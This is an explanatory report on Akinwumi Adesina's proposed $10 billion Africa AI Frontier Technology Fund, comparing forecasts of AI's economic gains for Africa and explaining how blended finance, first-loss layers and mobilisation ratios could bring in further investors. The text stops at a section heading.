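# Adesina's Proposed $10 Billion Africa AI Frontier Technology Fund

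## What Adesina proposed

The Africa AI Frontier Technology Fund is a proposed $10 billion fund for artificial intelligence and other advanced technology in Africa. Akinwumi Adesina, president of the African Development Bank from 2015 to 2025, proposed it on 3 November 2026 in a keynote in Abuja, Nigeria. He presented it as the first part of an effort to raise $50 billion over ten years. Few details about the Fund are public.

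Odoh (2026) gives the fullest wording in *Former AfDB President Adesina Proposes $10bn To Fund Africa's AI Technology*, a report in the Nigerian newspaper Leadership. Odoh quoted Adesina as calling the Fund "the anchor for a much larger ambition" to mobilise $50 billion over the next ten years for Africa's "scientific, technological and industrial transformation". Adesina also warned that the continent risks depending on other countries if it fails to invest in technology and innovation. Odoh transcribed the Fund's name as "African AI frontier Technology Fund", while Whitehead (2026) gave it as "Africa AI Frontier Technology Fund" in *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front*, a report published two days later by the news site iAfrica.

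Adesina proposed the $10 billion fund as an anchor, an early, large investor or fund whose commitment is meant to persuade others to invest. He hoped it would mobilise much of the rest of the $50 billion, meaning that it would bring in money from other investors alongside its own. The reasoning is that a pension fund in Toronto or Johannesburg has little wish to be the first investor in an unfamiliar market, but is more comfortable investing after a large investor has checked the books.

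The larger sum, $50 billion, is for scientific, technological and industrial transformation, which on a plain reading could include vaccine laboratories and battery plants as well as data centres. Describing all of it as funding for African AI would therefore misstate the proposal.

### The speaker and his standing

Adesina is an agricultural economist and former Nigerian minister of agriculture who went on to run the African Development Bank for ten years. The bank is a development finance institution, a publicly backed bank or fund that invests in poorer countries for development as well as financial return. Governments own the bank, and their backing lets it borrow cheaply and lend the money on. A serving president who wants a new fund has staff to design it and can take the design to a board that represents the shareholders, while a former president has to rely on his reputation and contacts.

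A week before the Abuja speech, on 27 October, Adesina met Nigeria's president, Bola Tinubu, to brief him on his decade at the bank. According to Premium Times' *Nigeria* (2026), he told journalists afterwards that he would help the country in any capacity but added, "I'm not looking for a job." No post was announced after the meeting. He therefore spoke in Abuja as a private advocate, and there is no available report of any institution committing money to the proposed $10 billion fund.

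His main position now is executive chairman of the Global Africa Investment Summit. Launching it in Dubai on 3 February 2026, Adesina (2026) described the Summit as a permanent platform, not only an annual event. It is meant to link large investors to mines, oil and gas, railways, ports, power plants and digital infrastructure owned by African states. He called Africa "asset rich but liquidity poor". He said investors go country by country, find incomplete information about what an asset earns, pay heavily for their own checks, and overestimate the risk as a result. The Summit is supposed to value the assets, group them into portfolios and reduce their risk before presenting them to asset managers, pension funds and sovereign wealth funds.

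Adesina founded the Summit with Margery Kraus, chairman of the advisory firm APCO. They worked on it from September 2025 with Linda Thomas-Greenfield, a former US ambassador to the United Nations. The presidents of Angola, Tanzania and Ghana came to the launch, and Mozambique's prime minister stood in for its president. Adesina read a supportive statement from Giorgia Meloni, Italy's prime minister, who offered to connect the Summit with the Mattei Plan, her government's investment programme for Africa.

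The Summit's contacts would be useful to anyone trying to raise $10 billion, but as Adesina described it, the Summit introduces investors to assets and has no capital of its own to contribute. It is unclear from the available reports whether he sees any role for it in the Fund.

The Summit would only partly suit the Fund. Adesina told his Dubai audience that the Summit would select assets for high quality, visible revenues, strong policy control and clear regional or global demand. A working port meets these criteria easily, and a data centre with customers already under contract might. A university laboratory or a two-year-old software company almost certainly would not, because neither has revenues an outside investor can inspect. If the Fund is to pay for research and young companies, it will need investors willing to wait longer for returns than those the Summit set out to attract.

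### The conference in Abuja

Adesina proposed the fund at the second Leadership Conference of the Oxford Global Think Tank, held at the Transcorp Hilton hotel. allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026), a preview from the Lagos newspaper This Day, describes the think tank as a non-partisan body, independent of government, that sponsors research and debate about development. Its founder, Arunma Oteh, has been an executive in residence at Oxford's Saïd Business School since January 2019. According to her profile there, *Arunma Oteh*, she was treasurer of the World Bank, head of Nigeria's Securities and Exchange Commission, and group treasurer of the African Development Bank.

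The think tank is young and has so far produced only ideas. Alex Otti, governor of Abia State in south-eastern Nigeria, gave the keynote at its first leadership conference in October 2025. Otti (2025), in *WE TRULY CAN DO BETTER*, argued that societies thrive or fall on the ideas their thought leaders spread, and that mineral wealth does not explain the gap between nations. The organisers planned to launch the think tank's first publication, a study of how to reform African mining, at the same event, according to Gatekeepers News' *Sanusi- Peterside To Lead Oxford Global Think Tank Leadership Conference*. A speech at such a conference can set an agenda, but it does not open a fundraising round, and the audience did not have to vote on anything.

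AI still had a prominent place on the 2026 programme. The theme was "Leadership for a Prosperous Future", and the organisers promised an AI report, an "AI Virtual Centre" and an exhibition. allAfrica's *African Leaders Converge On Abuja for Leadership Talks* (2026), a preview from the newspaper Daily Trust, listed among the expected guests Bosun Tijani, Nigeria's minister for the digital economy; Kanayo Awani, an executive vice-president of the African Export-Import Bank, which finances trade across the continent; Emomotimi Agama, who now heads the securities commission; and Gbenga Agboola, chief executive of the payments company Flutterwave. Anyone trying to set up an African technology fund would want to present the idea to people in these positions. The available reports do not say whether the four attended or, if they did, what they thought of it.

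### The October speeches

In speeches the previous month, October, Adesina argued for the kind of work the Fund is supposed to finance. These speeches are the best available guide to how he might want the money spent, but he gave them on other occasions and they are not the Fund's investment policy.

The first was at an awards ceremony in Johannesburg. Babatunde (2026), in *Adesina*, reported on 11 October that Adesina had identified AI, semiconductors, robotics, data science and cybersecurity as the fields most in need of investment. He also wanted better universities and laboratories, more computing infrastructure and a stronger industrial base, so that Africa's scientists and entrepreneurs could create technology and own the intellectual property. "Our ambition must go beyond teaching people how to use AI," he said, adding that people had to be prepared to build it.

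Computing infrastructure, or compute, means the specialised chips used to train and run AI models and the data centres that house them. It is the most expensive of the institutional items on that list. In semiconductors, one of the five fields, a single factory for leading-edge chips costs more than $10 billion, so the Fund could not build one, though it could easily afford chip design or the training of engineers. Investors can therefore learn little from a list of fields without the amounts planned for each.

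Adesina spoke about population in Lagos on Monday 12 October, at a colloquium convened by Seyi Tinubu, the Nigerian president's son. He cited a projection that one in four people in the world will be African by 2050, and argued that a growing population becomes an economic asset only if people have the skills, health and opportunities to be productive. He wanted education and skills, which he called "grey matter infrastructure", to have the same priority as roads and railways. He raised AI as part of this argument. According to the Daily Trust account carried by allAfrica (2026), he said that Africa must not become merely a consumer of technologies developed elsewhere, and urged innovators to make AI tools for local languages, businesses, farming and schools.

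The two speeches have similar aims but imply rather different investments. Chips, robots and laboratories take a lot of money and time. A small company could build a crop-advice service in Hausa in months, using a model that somebody else trained. Adesina may well want both, but spending more of the $10 billion on one would leave less for the other, and he does not rank them in either speech, as reported.

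In Lagos, he also named poor schooling, scarce finance, unreliable electricity and weak institutions as obstacles, none of which a technology fund can remove by itself. He spoke hopefully of an initiative to help young entrepreneurs with finance. A second account of the speech, from the newspaper Vanguard via allAfrica (2026), mentions this initiative without giving its name or size. Neither account mentions the $10 billion Fund, and the initiative could be an early form of it or something else.

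### What is stated, ambiguous and unreported

The word "frontier" in the Fund's name could mean two things. In AI, a frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time, and a handful of American and Chinese companies make nearly all of them. In development policy, "frontier technology" is a much looser term for new technologies, including AI, robotics and biotechnology. The Johannesburg list suggests that Adesina meant the looser sense. If so, the Fund's name does not imply that it will build an African rival to the leading models, and the Fund could spend well under $10 billion on AI.

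It is also unclear whether the $50 billion includes the $10 billion. If it does, other investors must supply $40 billion; if not, they must supply the full $50 billion, bringing the total to $60 billion. An anchor investment is normally part of the total, which favours the first reading, but the quoted sentence fits either.

The timing is also unclear. Grammatically, the ten-year period applies to the $50 billion, not to the Fund's own $10 billion. Adesina might want the $10 billion in place at the start, as the idea of an anchor suggests, or he might expect to collect it at an average of $1 billion a year. In the second case, the money meant to reassure others would arrive only gradually over the decade.

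It is unclear when Adesina first made the proposal. Odoh quotes him as saying "I proposed", which may be a slip of speech or transcription for "I propose", or may refer to an earlier occasion.

The table sorts the terms by how firmly the coverage establishes them. "Unreported" means that the available reports give no information on that term. Adesina may have addressed some of these points at the event.

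| Term | Status | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the Fund | Stated | $10 billion |
| Size and period of the wider effort | Stated | $50 billion over ten years |
| Purpose of the wider effort | Stated | Scientific, technological and industrial transformation, so not AI alone |
| Role of the Fund | Stated in outline | Anchor for the $50 billion; the mechanism is unreported |
| Whether the $10 billion counts towards the $50 billion | Ambiguous | Total of $50 billion or $60 billion |
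| Meaning of "frontier technology" | Ambiguous | Probably several technologies, judging by the Johannesburg speech |
| When the $10 billion would be in place | Ambiguous | At the start, or over the decade |
| Date of the original proposal | Ambiguous | 3 November 2026, or earlier |
| Investors | Unreported | No government, bank or company named |
| Kind of money | Unreported | Could be grants, loans, shares or guarantees |
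| Host institution and governance | Unreported | No link reported to the African Development Bank or the Global Africa Investment Summit |
| Uses, and division among countries | Unreported | The October speeches offer hints only |
| Launch date and first milestones | Unreported | Nothing beyond the ten-year horizon |

The blank entries for investors and kind of money are the most serious. A $10 billion fund made of grants can pay for a laboratory that never earns anything, whereas loans at market rates have to be repaid with interest, probably in dollars, by borrowers who mostly earn in naira, shillings or rand.

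Announcements about development finance tend to blur the difference between pledges, commitments and disbursements. A pledge is a public promise, a commitment is a signed obligation to pay, and a disbursement is money actually paid out. In a hypothetical case, a government announces $500 million for the Fund at a summit. This is a pledge, which the government can let lapse with little consequence beyond embarrassment. A year later, its finance ministry signs an agreement for $300 million, which is a commitment. If $40 million has reached the Fund's account by the end of the following year, that is the disbursement and all the Fund can spend, although newspapers could accurately report any of the three figures.

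Adesina's $10 billion is at an earlier stage than all of these because nobody has yet promised to pay it. This distinguishes it from the similarly named AI 10 Billion Initiative. allAfrica's *African Development Bank and UNDP Advance Ai 10 Billion Initiative* (2026) describes that initiative as a separate plan under which the African Development Bank and the United Nations Development Programme aim to arrange $1 billion a year for a decade. The two are easy to confuse because of the $10 billion figure and the ten-year span.

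### Reaction since the speech

News coverage up to early December 2026 shows no government, bank or investor publicly backing the Fund, offering to host it or turning it down. The closest to a relevant statement came from the African Development Bank, which Adesina used to lead. In November the bank warned that Africa was capturing only limited benefits from the global boom in AI and computing investment, as *Africa Is Missing Out on the Global AI Investment Boom, AfDB Warns* (Whitehead, 2026) reported two weeks after the speech. This is much the same problem Adesina described, but the warning does not show that the bank supports the Fund.

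A month of silence proves little either way, because development banks and finance ministries take far longer to approve anything of this size. The proposal also has no host, terms or named investors, so they have nothing definite to approve. It would be more telling if an institution agreed to draw up the Fund's terms and put its name to them.

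## The case for a large African AI fund

In the reports of his Abuja speech, Adesina proposes the Fund and warns against depending on other countries, but he does not spell out the argument connecting the two. A fair reconstruction has five steps:

1. AI will shape African economies.
2. Africa owns little of the money, computing and models that produce it.
3. Relying on foreign suppliers has economic and political costs.
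4. Private investors will not close the gap on their own.
5. Africa therefore needs a large pooled fund.

The evidence that Africa owns little is strong. Estimates of what AI will add to African incomes vary enormously, and the weakest part of the case is the claim that a shortage of money justifies a fund of this size.

### How much AI could add to African output

The forecast of up to $1 trillion comes from the African Development Bank's *Africa’s AI Productivity Gain* (2025). The report is dated June 2025, when Adesina still ran the bank, but the bank published it that December with a press release, *Africa’s Artificial Intelligence (AI) Revolution* (2025). The report projects that Africa's gross domestic product (GDP) in 2035 would be $4.23 trillion on the current path and $5.23 trillion with wide use of AI. The $1 trillion is therefore extra output in 2035 alone, equal to about 24% of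 the baseline, and not a total built up over a decade.

The bank's scenarios link this sum to Africa's share of a worldwide gain from AI. Capturing 1% of that gain would raise Africa's output by about $250 billion, and capturing 4% would raise it by $1 trillion. Both figures imply a worldwide gain of roughly $25 trillion, so the forecast depends on that number and on the assumed rise from 1% to 4%. African countries would have to improve data, compute, skills, trust and capital together to reach 4%. The bank scores the continent's readiness at 32 out of 100, compared with 68 for the G20 group of large economies. Africa's lowest score, 22, is for compute and digital infrastructure.

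Governments would also gain tax revenue. The Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay reported the bank's estimate of an extra $150 billion a year by 2035. A tenth of that would be $15 billion a year, more than the whole $10 billion Fund, though only part of the increase could be attributed to the Fund.

Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) reached much smaller numbers for sub-Saharan Africa. Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Potential*, multiplied three quantities for each sector of the economy: the share of tasks that AI can affect (exposure), the share of firms or workers using it (adoption), and the cost saving on those tasks. They then weighted each sector by its output relative to GDP and added up the results:

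productivity gain = sum over sectors of (weight × exposure × adoption × saving)

Suppose that AI can affect 20% of the tasks in banking, 10% of banks use it, and it cuts the cost of those tasks by 30%. Banking productivity then rises by 0.6%. If banking's output equals 5% of GDP, the whole economy gains 0.03%.

Because the terms are multiplied together, one low term keeps the total low, and two are low in sub-Saharan Africa. About 77% of jobs there consist mostly of work that AI had barely affected when the economists measured it, and fewer than 10% of people use AI. Under these conditions, Schindler and colleagues estimate that productivity would rise 0.2% over ten years and that extra investment would bring the gain in GDP to 0.4%. In their high-adoption scenario, productivity rises 2.1% and GDP 4%. Most of the improvement comes from faster adoption and better farm productivity, which both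 require reforms to power, internet access and skills.

The largest forecast has the least support. In a Fortune report, *AI and tech are potentially the biggest equalizers Africa has ever seen*, Ma (2025) quoted Kate Kallot's prediction that AI would add $2.9 trillion to Africa's economy over five years. Kallot founded Amini, which builds computing infrastructure for Africa, and the report gives no method for her figure. The same number appears in TechTrends (2025) alongside an annual GDP increase of 3%, but the two are hard to reconcile. An extra 3% a year, compounded for five years on an economy of about $3 trillion, adds roughly $1.4 trillion in total. If the $2.9 trillion is instead added output in a single year, AI would have to nearly double the African economy by 2030.

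| Forecast | Gain | Place and period | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| African Development Bank | $250 billion to $1 trillion in annual output | Africa, 2035 | Assumed share of a worldwide gain |
| Schindler and colleagues | 0.4% to 4% of GDP | Sub-Saharan Africa, after ten years | Tasks, adoption and cost savings by sector |
| Kallot, reported by Ma | $2.9 trillion, annual or cumulative unclear | Africa, over five years from 2025 | None given |

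The forecasts differ in region, period and whether they count one year or several, but their assumptions about adoption matter most. A 4% gain on the bank's 2035 baseline would be worth about $170 billion, a sixth of the bank's $1 trillion forecast.

The IMF range is the better guide because readers can inspect and change each term. It probably underestimates the technology, since it measures exposure against AI systems that newer ones have surpassed. The IMF paper says that its assumed cost saving of about 30% may be outdated.

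Recent African history gives some reason for caution, however. Mobile phones and mobile money spread across the continent between 2000 and 2023, but the UN Economic Commission for Africa's *Growth through innovation* (2025) found that productivity made no significant contribution to Africa's growth in that period.

### Africa's share of investment and capacity

Africa has about a fifth of the world's people. According to Kraus's *AI risks making global inequality worse*, the continent's 54 countries received 0.05% of private AI investment in 2024, while the G7 countries received over 80% and China 6%.

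More recent figures are similar. The OECD's *AI firms capture 61 percent of global venture capital in 2025* (2026) put worldwide venture capital investment in AI firms at $258.7 billion in 2025. Whitehead's *South Africa Leads Egypt on AI Funding* (2026) counted about $55 million for South African AI start-ups and $22 million for Egyptian ones in 2026 up to early November. Together that is 0.03% of the previous year's world total. The count covers only disclosed deals by core AI companies in two countries, but even if these deals were only a tenth of the continent's AI funding, the share would still be 0.3%.

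Funding totals for African start-ups of all kinds are much larger, but they vary widely by source. *Africa's Startup Spring* (2026) cites the research firm Briter's figure of $3.3 billion for the first half of 2026. Quarterly figures in allAfrica's *African Tech Startups Secure $583 Million in Q3 Funding* (2026), a report from Daba Finance, add up to $642 million for the same six months. Briter counts "Africa-focused" ventures, including Zipline, an American drone-delivery company that raised $950 million. Daba Finance must have left Zipline out, since that deal alone exceeds its total. Briter also seems to include loans.

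*Partech Reports African Startups Funding Rebound to $4.1 Billion* (Ncube, 2026) gives a total for 2025 that also appears to include debt. The total is a little under 1% of the $427.1 billion the OECD counts as world venture capital, and the share would be smaller without the debt. Even so, Africa's share of all start-up funding looks many times larger than its share of AI funding. Investors who already fund African payments and delivery companies are evidently finding few AI companies to back.

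Analysts measure data-centre capacity by the electrical power available to the computers inside, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW). Radio Algérie's *Africa on Track to Triple Its Data Center Capacity by 2030* (2026) gives the Africa Data Centres Association's February count as 360 MW active, 238 MW under construction and 656 MW planned. The association put Africa's share of world capacity at 0.6%. Okonji's *Despite Infrastructure Growth, Africa Accounts for Less Than 1% of Global Compute* (2026) reported an estimate of 500 to 600 MW from the consultancy Xalam Analytics in April. An official of the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private-sector arm, equated about 500 MW with 1% of the world total. The Guardian Nigeria's *Africa’s digital capacity lags as 1.4b people shares 1% compute power* reported his estimate alongside a world total of 122 GW, of which 500 MW would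 be 0.4%.

These counts cover data centres of all kinds. Schindler and colleagues note that those in sub-Saharan Africa mainly serve telecommunications and ordinary cloud computing, so Africa's share of AI compute may be even lower.

In its November 2026 outlook, the African Development Bank said Africa was making only modest gains from the AI boom and expected little benefit in the short or medium term. African economies have little presence in AI-related activity, the bank said, and take part mainly as suppliers of low-value raw materials (Camara, 2026, reporting from Senegal in *Intelligence artificielle : l’Afrique peut gagner 1 000 milliards de dollars*). The bank still holds to its trillion-dollar projection for 2035, so it is forecasting a sharp improvement within nine years.

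Adesina's $10 billion would hardly change Africa's share of world data-centre capacity. The five largest technology companies will spend about $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, or about $10 billion every five days, according to projections that Schindler and colleagues cite. The Africa Data Centres Association expects Africa to stay at or below 0.6% of world capacity in 2030 even if builders complete every planned project. Improving African researchers' access to computing is a more sensible target. Only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have reliable use of the powerful computers that research requires, and some wait up to six days for a result that a colleague in a G7 country gets in 30 minutes. A few thousand well-managed chips could shorten that wait.

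### Three kinds of dependence

"Dependence" covers several problems, and money helps with some far more than others.

One form of dependence is foreign ownership of infrastructure. Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 have announced a $1 billion data-centre campus in Kenya, and the Chinese company Tencent has announced a $2 billion investment in cloud computing in Africa. Profits from such projects go abroad, and foreign companies decide where to expand. But the host country gets the infrastructure without paying for it, and Schindler and colleagues point out that competition between Western and Chinese investors can lower prices. The Fund could reduce this dependence directly by buying shares in data centres or building its own, though it would still be buying foreign chips to put in them.

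Money can only partly protect African users from foreign control over access to AI. A Nairobi hospital could keep its records in a Kenyan-owned data centre and still lose its diagnostic software overnight if an American supplier changed its terms or a foreign government restricted exports. With enough funding, the hospital could instead keep a copy of an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, and use it on chips already in the country. The supplier could not switch that copy off. But the chips would eventually wear out, and an African fund could not replace them if a foreign government refused to grant an export licence.

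African users also depend on models that serve their languages and needs poorly. Ma reported that Kallot told a Fortune conference in Riyadh that nearly a billion Africans are offline, while developers train language models on internet data. The resulting gaps have practical consequences. Schindler and colleagues cite a finding that farmers are 60% more likely to adopt a technique when advice comes in their own language. They also describe Masakhane, a volunteer research community with more than 1,000 participants in 30 countries, which builds open datasets and tools for African languages. Paying people to record, transcribe and check speech costs far less than building data centres, so each dollar spent on this work would probably reduce dependence most. But the work is a weak argument for a $10 billion fund, since a much smaller one could pay for it.

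### Whether private investors would come anyway

Schindler and colleagues doubt that private money will arrive at scale without public help. Investors in African infrastructure face unstable currencies, risky projects and difficulty selling their stakes. In the sub-Saharan sectors that attracted the most private participation, roughly half of projects relied on public support, usually co-financing or guarantees.

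The shortfall in data centres looks real but limited. McKinsey, a consultancy quoted by the World Economic Forum, estimates that African demand will rise from about 0.4 GW to between 1.5 and 2.2 GW by 2030. The Africa Data Centres Association counts about 1.25 GW across existing, unfinished and planned sites. Even if all of them open, which would be unusual, capacity will fall 0.25 to 0.95 GW short of 2030 demand.

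Young companies and smaller countries have a harder time raising private capital. Briter found that ten ventures took 65% of all start-up funding in the first half of 2026. Tech Cabal's *African Startup Funding Hits $2.1 Billion in 2026* (2026) describes early-stage founders turning to government grants and fellowships instead of venture capital. Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa received about 84% of the continent's venture capital in 2024. If the Fund put most of its money into large data centres around Johannesburg or Nairobi, it would join investors who are already there. The shortage of private capital is a reason to fund the places and companies those investors avoid, where losses will be higher.

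### Why a pooled fund, and why $10 billion

Pooling makes economic sense because a small country may have too few customers to fill a large data centre and too few specialists to run one, while several neighbours together could have enough of both. The African Development Bank also warns that the gains will shrink if only eight or ten countries become ready for AI.

The size is harder to justify. In its 2025 report, the African Development Bank asked for less, an initial $4 billion for a proposed Africa AI Growth & Innovation Fund, with guarantees covering the first 20% of losses. It also reported that African start-ups working in or near AI had raised just over $500 million since 2021. Spread over a decade, Adesina's Fund would provide $1 billion a year, about twice that total. The start-ups could not use that much money well, so most of it would have to go to data centres, power, laboratories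 and training, or to other technologies.

Useful AI may also need less of this equipment than the $10 billion figure suggests. African Business' *Strengthening Africa's AI Foundations* (2025) describes a World Bank report that favours small, local systems for jobs such as spotting crop disease and assessing credit. Many of these systems run on phones or mid-priced cloud services.

A lack of money may not be the main problem. In an October press release on their AI 10 Billion Initiative, the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme said that capital for energy, data and skills already exists among governments, development banks and private investors, and "needs a shared focus". If they are right, Africa needs coordination more than another fund. Adesina could reply that investors coordinate better when the organizer is also putting in money.

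### Electricity, schools and clinics first

Even a well-designed AI fund might be a poor use of scarce money. John Omo, secretary-general of the African Telecommunications Union, supports AI but said, as TechTrends reported, that "we must begin by tackling connectivity challenges," especially for women, rural people and those with little income or schooling.

Schindler and colleagues supply much of the evidence for this order of priorities:

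- About half of sub-Saharan Africa's people lack reliable power. The region adds 35 million electricity users a year, but population growth cuts the net gain to 5 million.
- Some 78% of firms report regular power cuts, and average losses come to 8.4% of annual sales.
- Only 38% of people in Africa used the internet in 2024, against 68% worldwide.
- About 9% of young people in sub-Saharan Africa enrol in higher education, against roughly 40% worldwide.

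The losses from power cuts look more urgent than an AI gain of 0.4% of GDP over ten years under present conditions, although the losses are measured in sales rather than GDP. Public money is also short. DevelopmentAid's *Africa's growth holds firm at 4.2 percent in 2026 amid global turbulence* reports an African Development Bank estimate that the continent needs another $1.3 trillion a year to meet the UN's development goals. The bank warned in its November outlook that 22 countries were at risk of debt distress, according to Camara (2026), in *Afrique : la BAD prévoit 4,6 % de croissance en 2026*. Finance ministers in those countries would need a strong reason to borrow for AI before paying nurses.

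These figures show how severe the shortages are, but not what a dollar spent on each would return. A proper comparison would need the returns on the Fund's actual projects, and nobody has named those projects.

Supporters of AI investment can answer that each of the two kinds of spending raises the return on the other. The best evidence comes from fairly cheap applications. Schindler and colleagues cite a study of nearly 40,000 patient visits in Kenya in which AI support cut diagnostic errors by 16% and treatment errors by 13%. They also cite a six-week chatbot tutoring programme in Nigerian secondary schools that produced gains equal to about two years of ordinary schooling. Spending on tools like these is also spending on health and education. Some farm advice services work by text message, so farmers can use them without a smartphone or a fast connection.

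Trials in five African countries provide the clearest evidence that digital farm advice works better with complementary inputs. Advice alone raised yields by up to 15%, while advice with those inputs raised them by 20% to 30%. These results favor a fund that pays for both over one that pays only for the AI.

The reply is weaker for large data centres. A data centre buys a lot of power on long contracts, which can persuade investors to finance a new power station that also supplies nearby homes. But it can also take power from a grid that already has too little. Schindler and colleagues think the outcome depends on how governments write the power contracts and the rules for extending the grid.

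How much the Fund would take from schools and clinics also depends on whose money it uses. A pension fund choosing between Adesina's Fund and American government bonds would not have funded a clinic in Niger, but an aid ministry asked for a grant or a guarantee might have. If the Fund copied the African Development Bank's design and covered the first 20% of losses, about $2 billion of the $10 billion would need such grants or guarantees, and this $2 billion would compete most directly with other aid.

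## How $10 billion could draw in $50 billion

Adesina's $10 billion has to bring in $40 billion or $50 billion from other investors. Funds with similar aims mostly rely on blended finance, which uses public or charitable money on easier terms to make an investment acceptable to private investors.

### What an anchor can offer other investors

Suppose a company wants to build a $100 million data centre in Accra. An insurer in London is interested in investing but worries that customers will not come, that the power will fail, or that the Ghanaian cedi will fall against the dollar. The Fund could persuade the insurer in several ways.

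The Fund could begin with project preparation, paying for engineering studies, permits and a draft power contract. This might cost a few million dollars, which the Fund would lose if the site proved unsuitable. But the insurer cannot assess the project without this work. *Blended finance in the poorest countries* (Attridge and Engen, 2019), a study for the think tank ODI, named a lack of investable projects as one of the main obstacles to blended finance in low-income countries.

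The Fund could also co-invest, which means buying $20 million of the data centre's shares alongside the insurer on the same terms. If the shares lose 15% of their value, both investors lose 15% of what they put in. The insurer gets no protection, but it does get a partner that has checked the project and may have some influence with the Ghanaian government.

To give the insurer real protection, the Fund would have to agree to lose money first. Investors in a project are repaid in an agreed order. Holders of senior debt are repaid first, while first-loss capital is repaid last and absorbs losses before any other investor loses anything. If the Fund's $20 million is first-loss capital, the project can lose $20 million before the insurer loses anything. Many funds divide their own investors in the same way, sometimes with a middle layer, called mezzanine, between the two. These are called structured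 funds, as opposed to flat funds, in which all investors share losses equally.

A guarantee gives similar protection without cash up front. The Fund promises to cover some or all of a lender's loss if the borrower defaults. Guarantees brought in 31% of the private money that development finance mobilised in Africa from 2021 to 2024, more than any other method, according to the OECD's *Private Finance Mobilisation Report 2026*. A fund that expects few defaults can in theory guarantee far more lending than it has cash. However, *Development finance institutions* (Attridge and Gouett, 2021) found that these institutions' capital rules treat a guarantee much like a loan, and that private investors often consider guarantees slow and complicated.

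Protecting investors from losses lowers the return they demand. An investor who sees a one-in-five chance of losing 15% expects to lose 3% on average, and wants at least that much extra return. If the Fund takes the loss instead, the investor can accept a lower rate, which the data centre may be able to afford. The OECD's *Navigating Concessionality in Structured Funds to De-risk Private Finance* (2026) cites a World Bank evaluation of deals in poor countries, which found that prices would have been 5 to 30 percentage points higher without subsidy.

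### The arithmetic

The mobilisation ratio is the number of outside dollars that each dollar of the anchor's own money brings in. The total follows from it:

total investment = Fund's own money × (1 + mobilisation ratio)

Each Fund dollar must bring in $4 if the $50 billion includes the Fund's $10 billion, or $5 if it doesn't.

| Outside dollars per Fund dollar | Outside money | Total |
|---|---|---|
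| 0.5 | $5 billion | $15 billion |
| 1 | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| 2 | $20 billion | $30 billion |
| 4 | $40 billion | $50 billion |
| 5 | $50 billion | $60 billion |

Over ten years, $50 billion averages $5 billion a year, of which $4 billion would come from outside on the first reading. By comparison, the African Development Bank reported mobilising $4.3 billion of private money across all sectors in 2024, according to the MDB Task Force on Mobilization's *Mobilization of Private Finance 2024* (2026). The task force consists of multilateral development banks (MDBs) and European development finance institutions. Adesina's Fund would therefore have to bring in about as much each year as the bank he used to run, without that bank's staff, credit rating or sixty years of lending.

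The institutions together mobilised $20.8 billion in Africa in 2024, excluding North Africa, which the task force groups with the Middle East. They mobilised $4.25 billion for communications, the category closest to digital infrastructure, across all low- and middle-income countries. The $50 billion effort also covers industry, where the sums are larger, so the Fund would not depend on technology alone. Climate projects, the most fashionable use of blended finance, attracted a record $20.2 billion of it worldwide in 2023 and $15.5 billion in 2024, according to ImpactAlpha's *Institutional investors warm to blended climate finance*.

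The Fund could reach $50 billion with a lower ratio by using its money more than once. Suppose it lent out $10 billion, got everything back after five years and lent it again. A ratio of 1.5 each time would produce $50 billion of investment, $30 billion of it from outside. But this assumes no losses, and most infrastructure borrowers take much longer than five years to repay.

Borrowing by the projects could also bring the total to $50 billion. If other investors matched the Fund dollar for dollar, it would have $20 billion to invest. If each project then borrowed $1.50 from banks for every dollar it received, the loans would add $30 billion. It is debatable whether the Fund should get credit for those loans.

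### Who pays when projects lose money

In a hypothetical case, the Fund puts its entire $10 billion into a first-loss layer under $50 billion of projects, and other investors supply the remaining $40 billion as senior debt. If the projects lose 15% of their value, or $7.5 billion, the Fund absorbs the entire loss, which is 75% of its money, and the other investors lose nothing.

The table shows what happens at other loss rates. The last column assumes instead that all investors share losses equally.

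| Loss on the projects | Fund's loss, taking losses first | Other investors' loss | Fund's loss, sharing equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, or $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion (25% of the Fund) | None | $0.5 billion |
| 15%, or $7.5 billion | $7.5 billion (75%) | None | $1.5 billion |
| 20%, or $10 billion | $10 billion (100%) | None | $2 billion |
| 30%, or $15 billion | $10 billion (100%) | $5 billion (12.5% of their money) | $3 billion |

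The example leaves out interest and dividends, which would offset some of the losses. It also treats the $50 billion as a single pool. If the Fund backed each project separately, a few large failures could cause senior lenders to lose money even if the average loss stayed below 20%.

A higher mobilisation ratio makes the Fund more fragile. If the Fund supplies a share *s* of each project, the ratio is (1 − *s*)/*s*, and a loss of *s* across the projects wipes out its capital. With a 10% layer, the ratio is nine to one and the Fund could support $100 billion of projects, but a 10% loss on them would use up its entire $10 billion. A 50% layer lowers the ratio to one to one, but a 15% loss on the resulting $20 billion of projects would cost the Fund only $3 billion, leaving it with $7 billion to invest again.

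If the whole Fund takes first losses, all $10 billion has to come from governments or donors who can afford to lose it, compared with $2 billion under the African Development Bank's design. A pension fund could still invest, but only as part of the $40 billion.

Whether 15% is a realistic loss depends on the projects. The OECD describes ILX, a fund backed mainly by Dutch pension savings, which buys shares of loans that development banks have arranged in poorer countries and has no first-loss layer. Its managers had seen the development banks' private records of past defaults and concluded that losses were much lower than most investors supposed. Lending to a data centre with long contracts from a telephone company might carry similar risk. Investments in young AI companies would be riskier, and losses on a portfolio of them could quickly use up a 20% first-loss layer.

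Attridge and Gouett describe the wider problem as a trilemma. Governments want development finance institutions to mobilise large amounts of private money, open up new markets in the poorest countries, and stay solvent. The institutions have tended to protect their capital. In 2021, 42% of their blended finance was in senior debt and only 11% in subordinated debt, which is repaid after senior debt, according to figures the OECD cites.

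Donors and development banks seem to mobilise less private money when they avoid risk, especially in Africa. From 2016 to 2023, they made 93 commitments to the riskiest layers of funds investing there, which mobilised $6.8 billion of private money. Their 455 commitments to flat funds mobilised $5.7 billion. The OECD figures give the number of commitments, not their size, so larger commitments may explain part of the difference.

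A fund can also cover more of the potential losses than lenders require. If lenders to a Johannesburg data centre would have accepted a 5% first-loss layer, a 20% layer ties up money that could have supported a riskier project in Niger.

### The ratios that others have achieved

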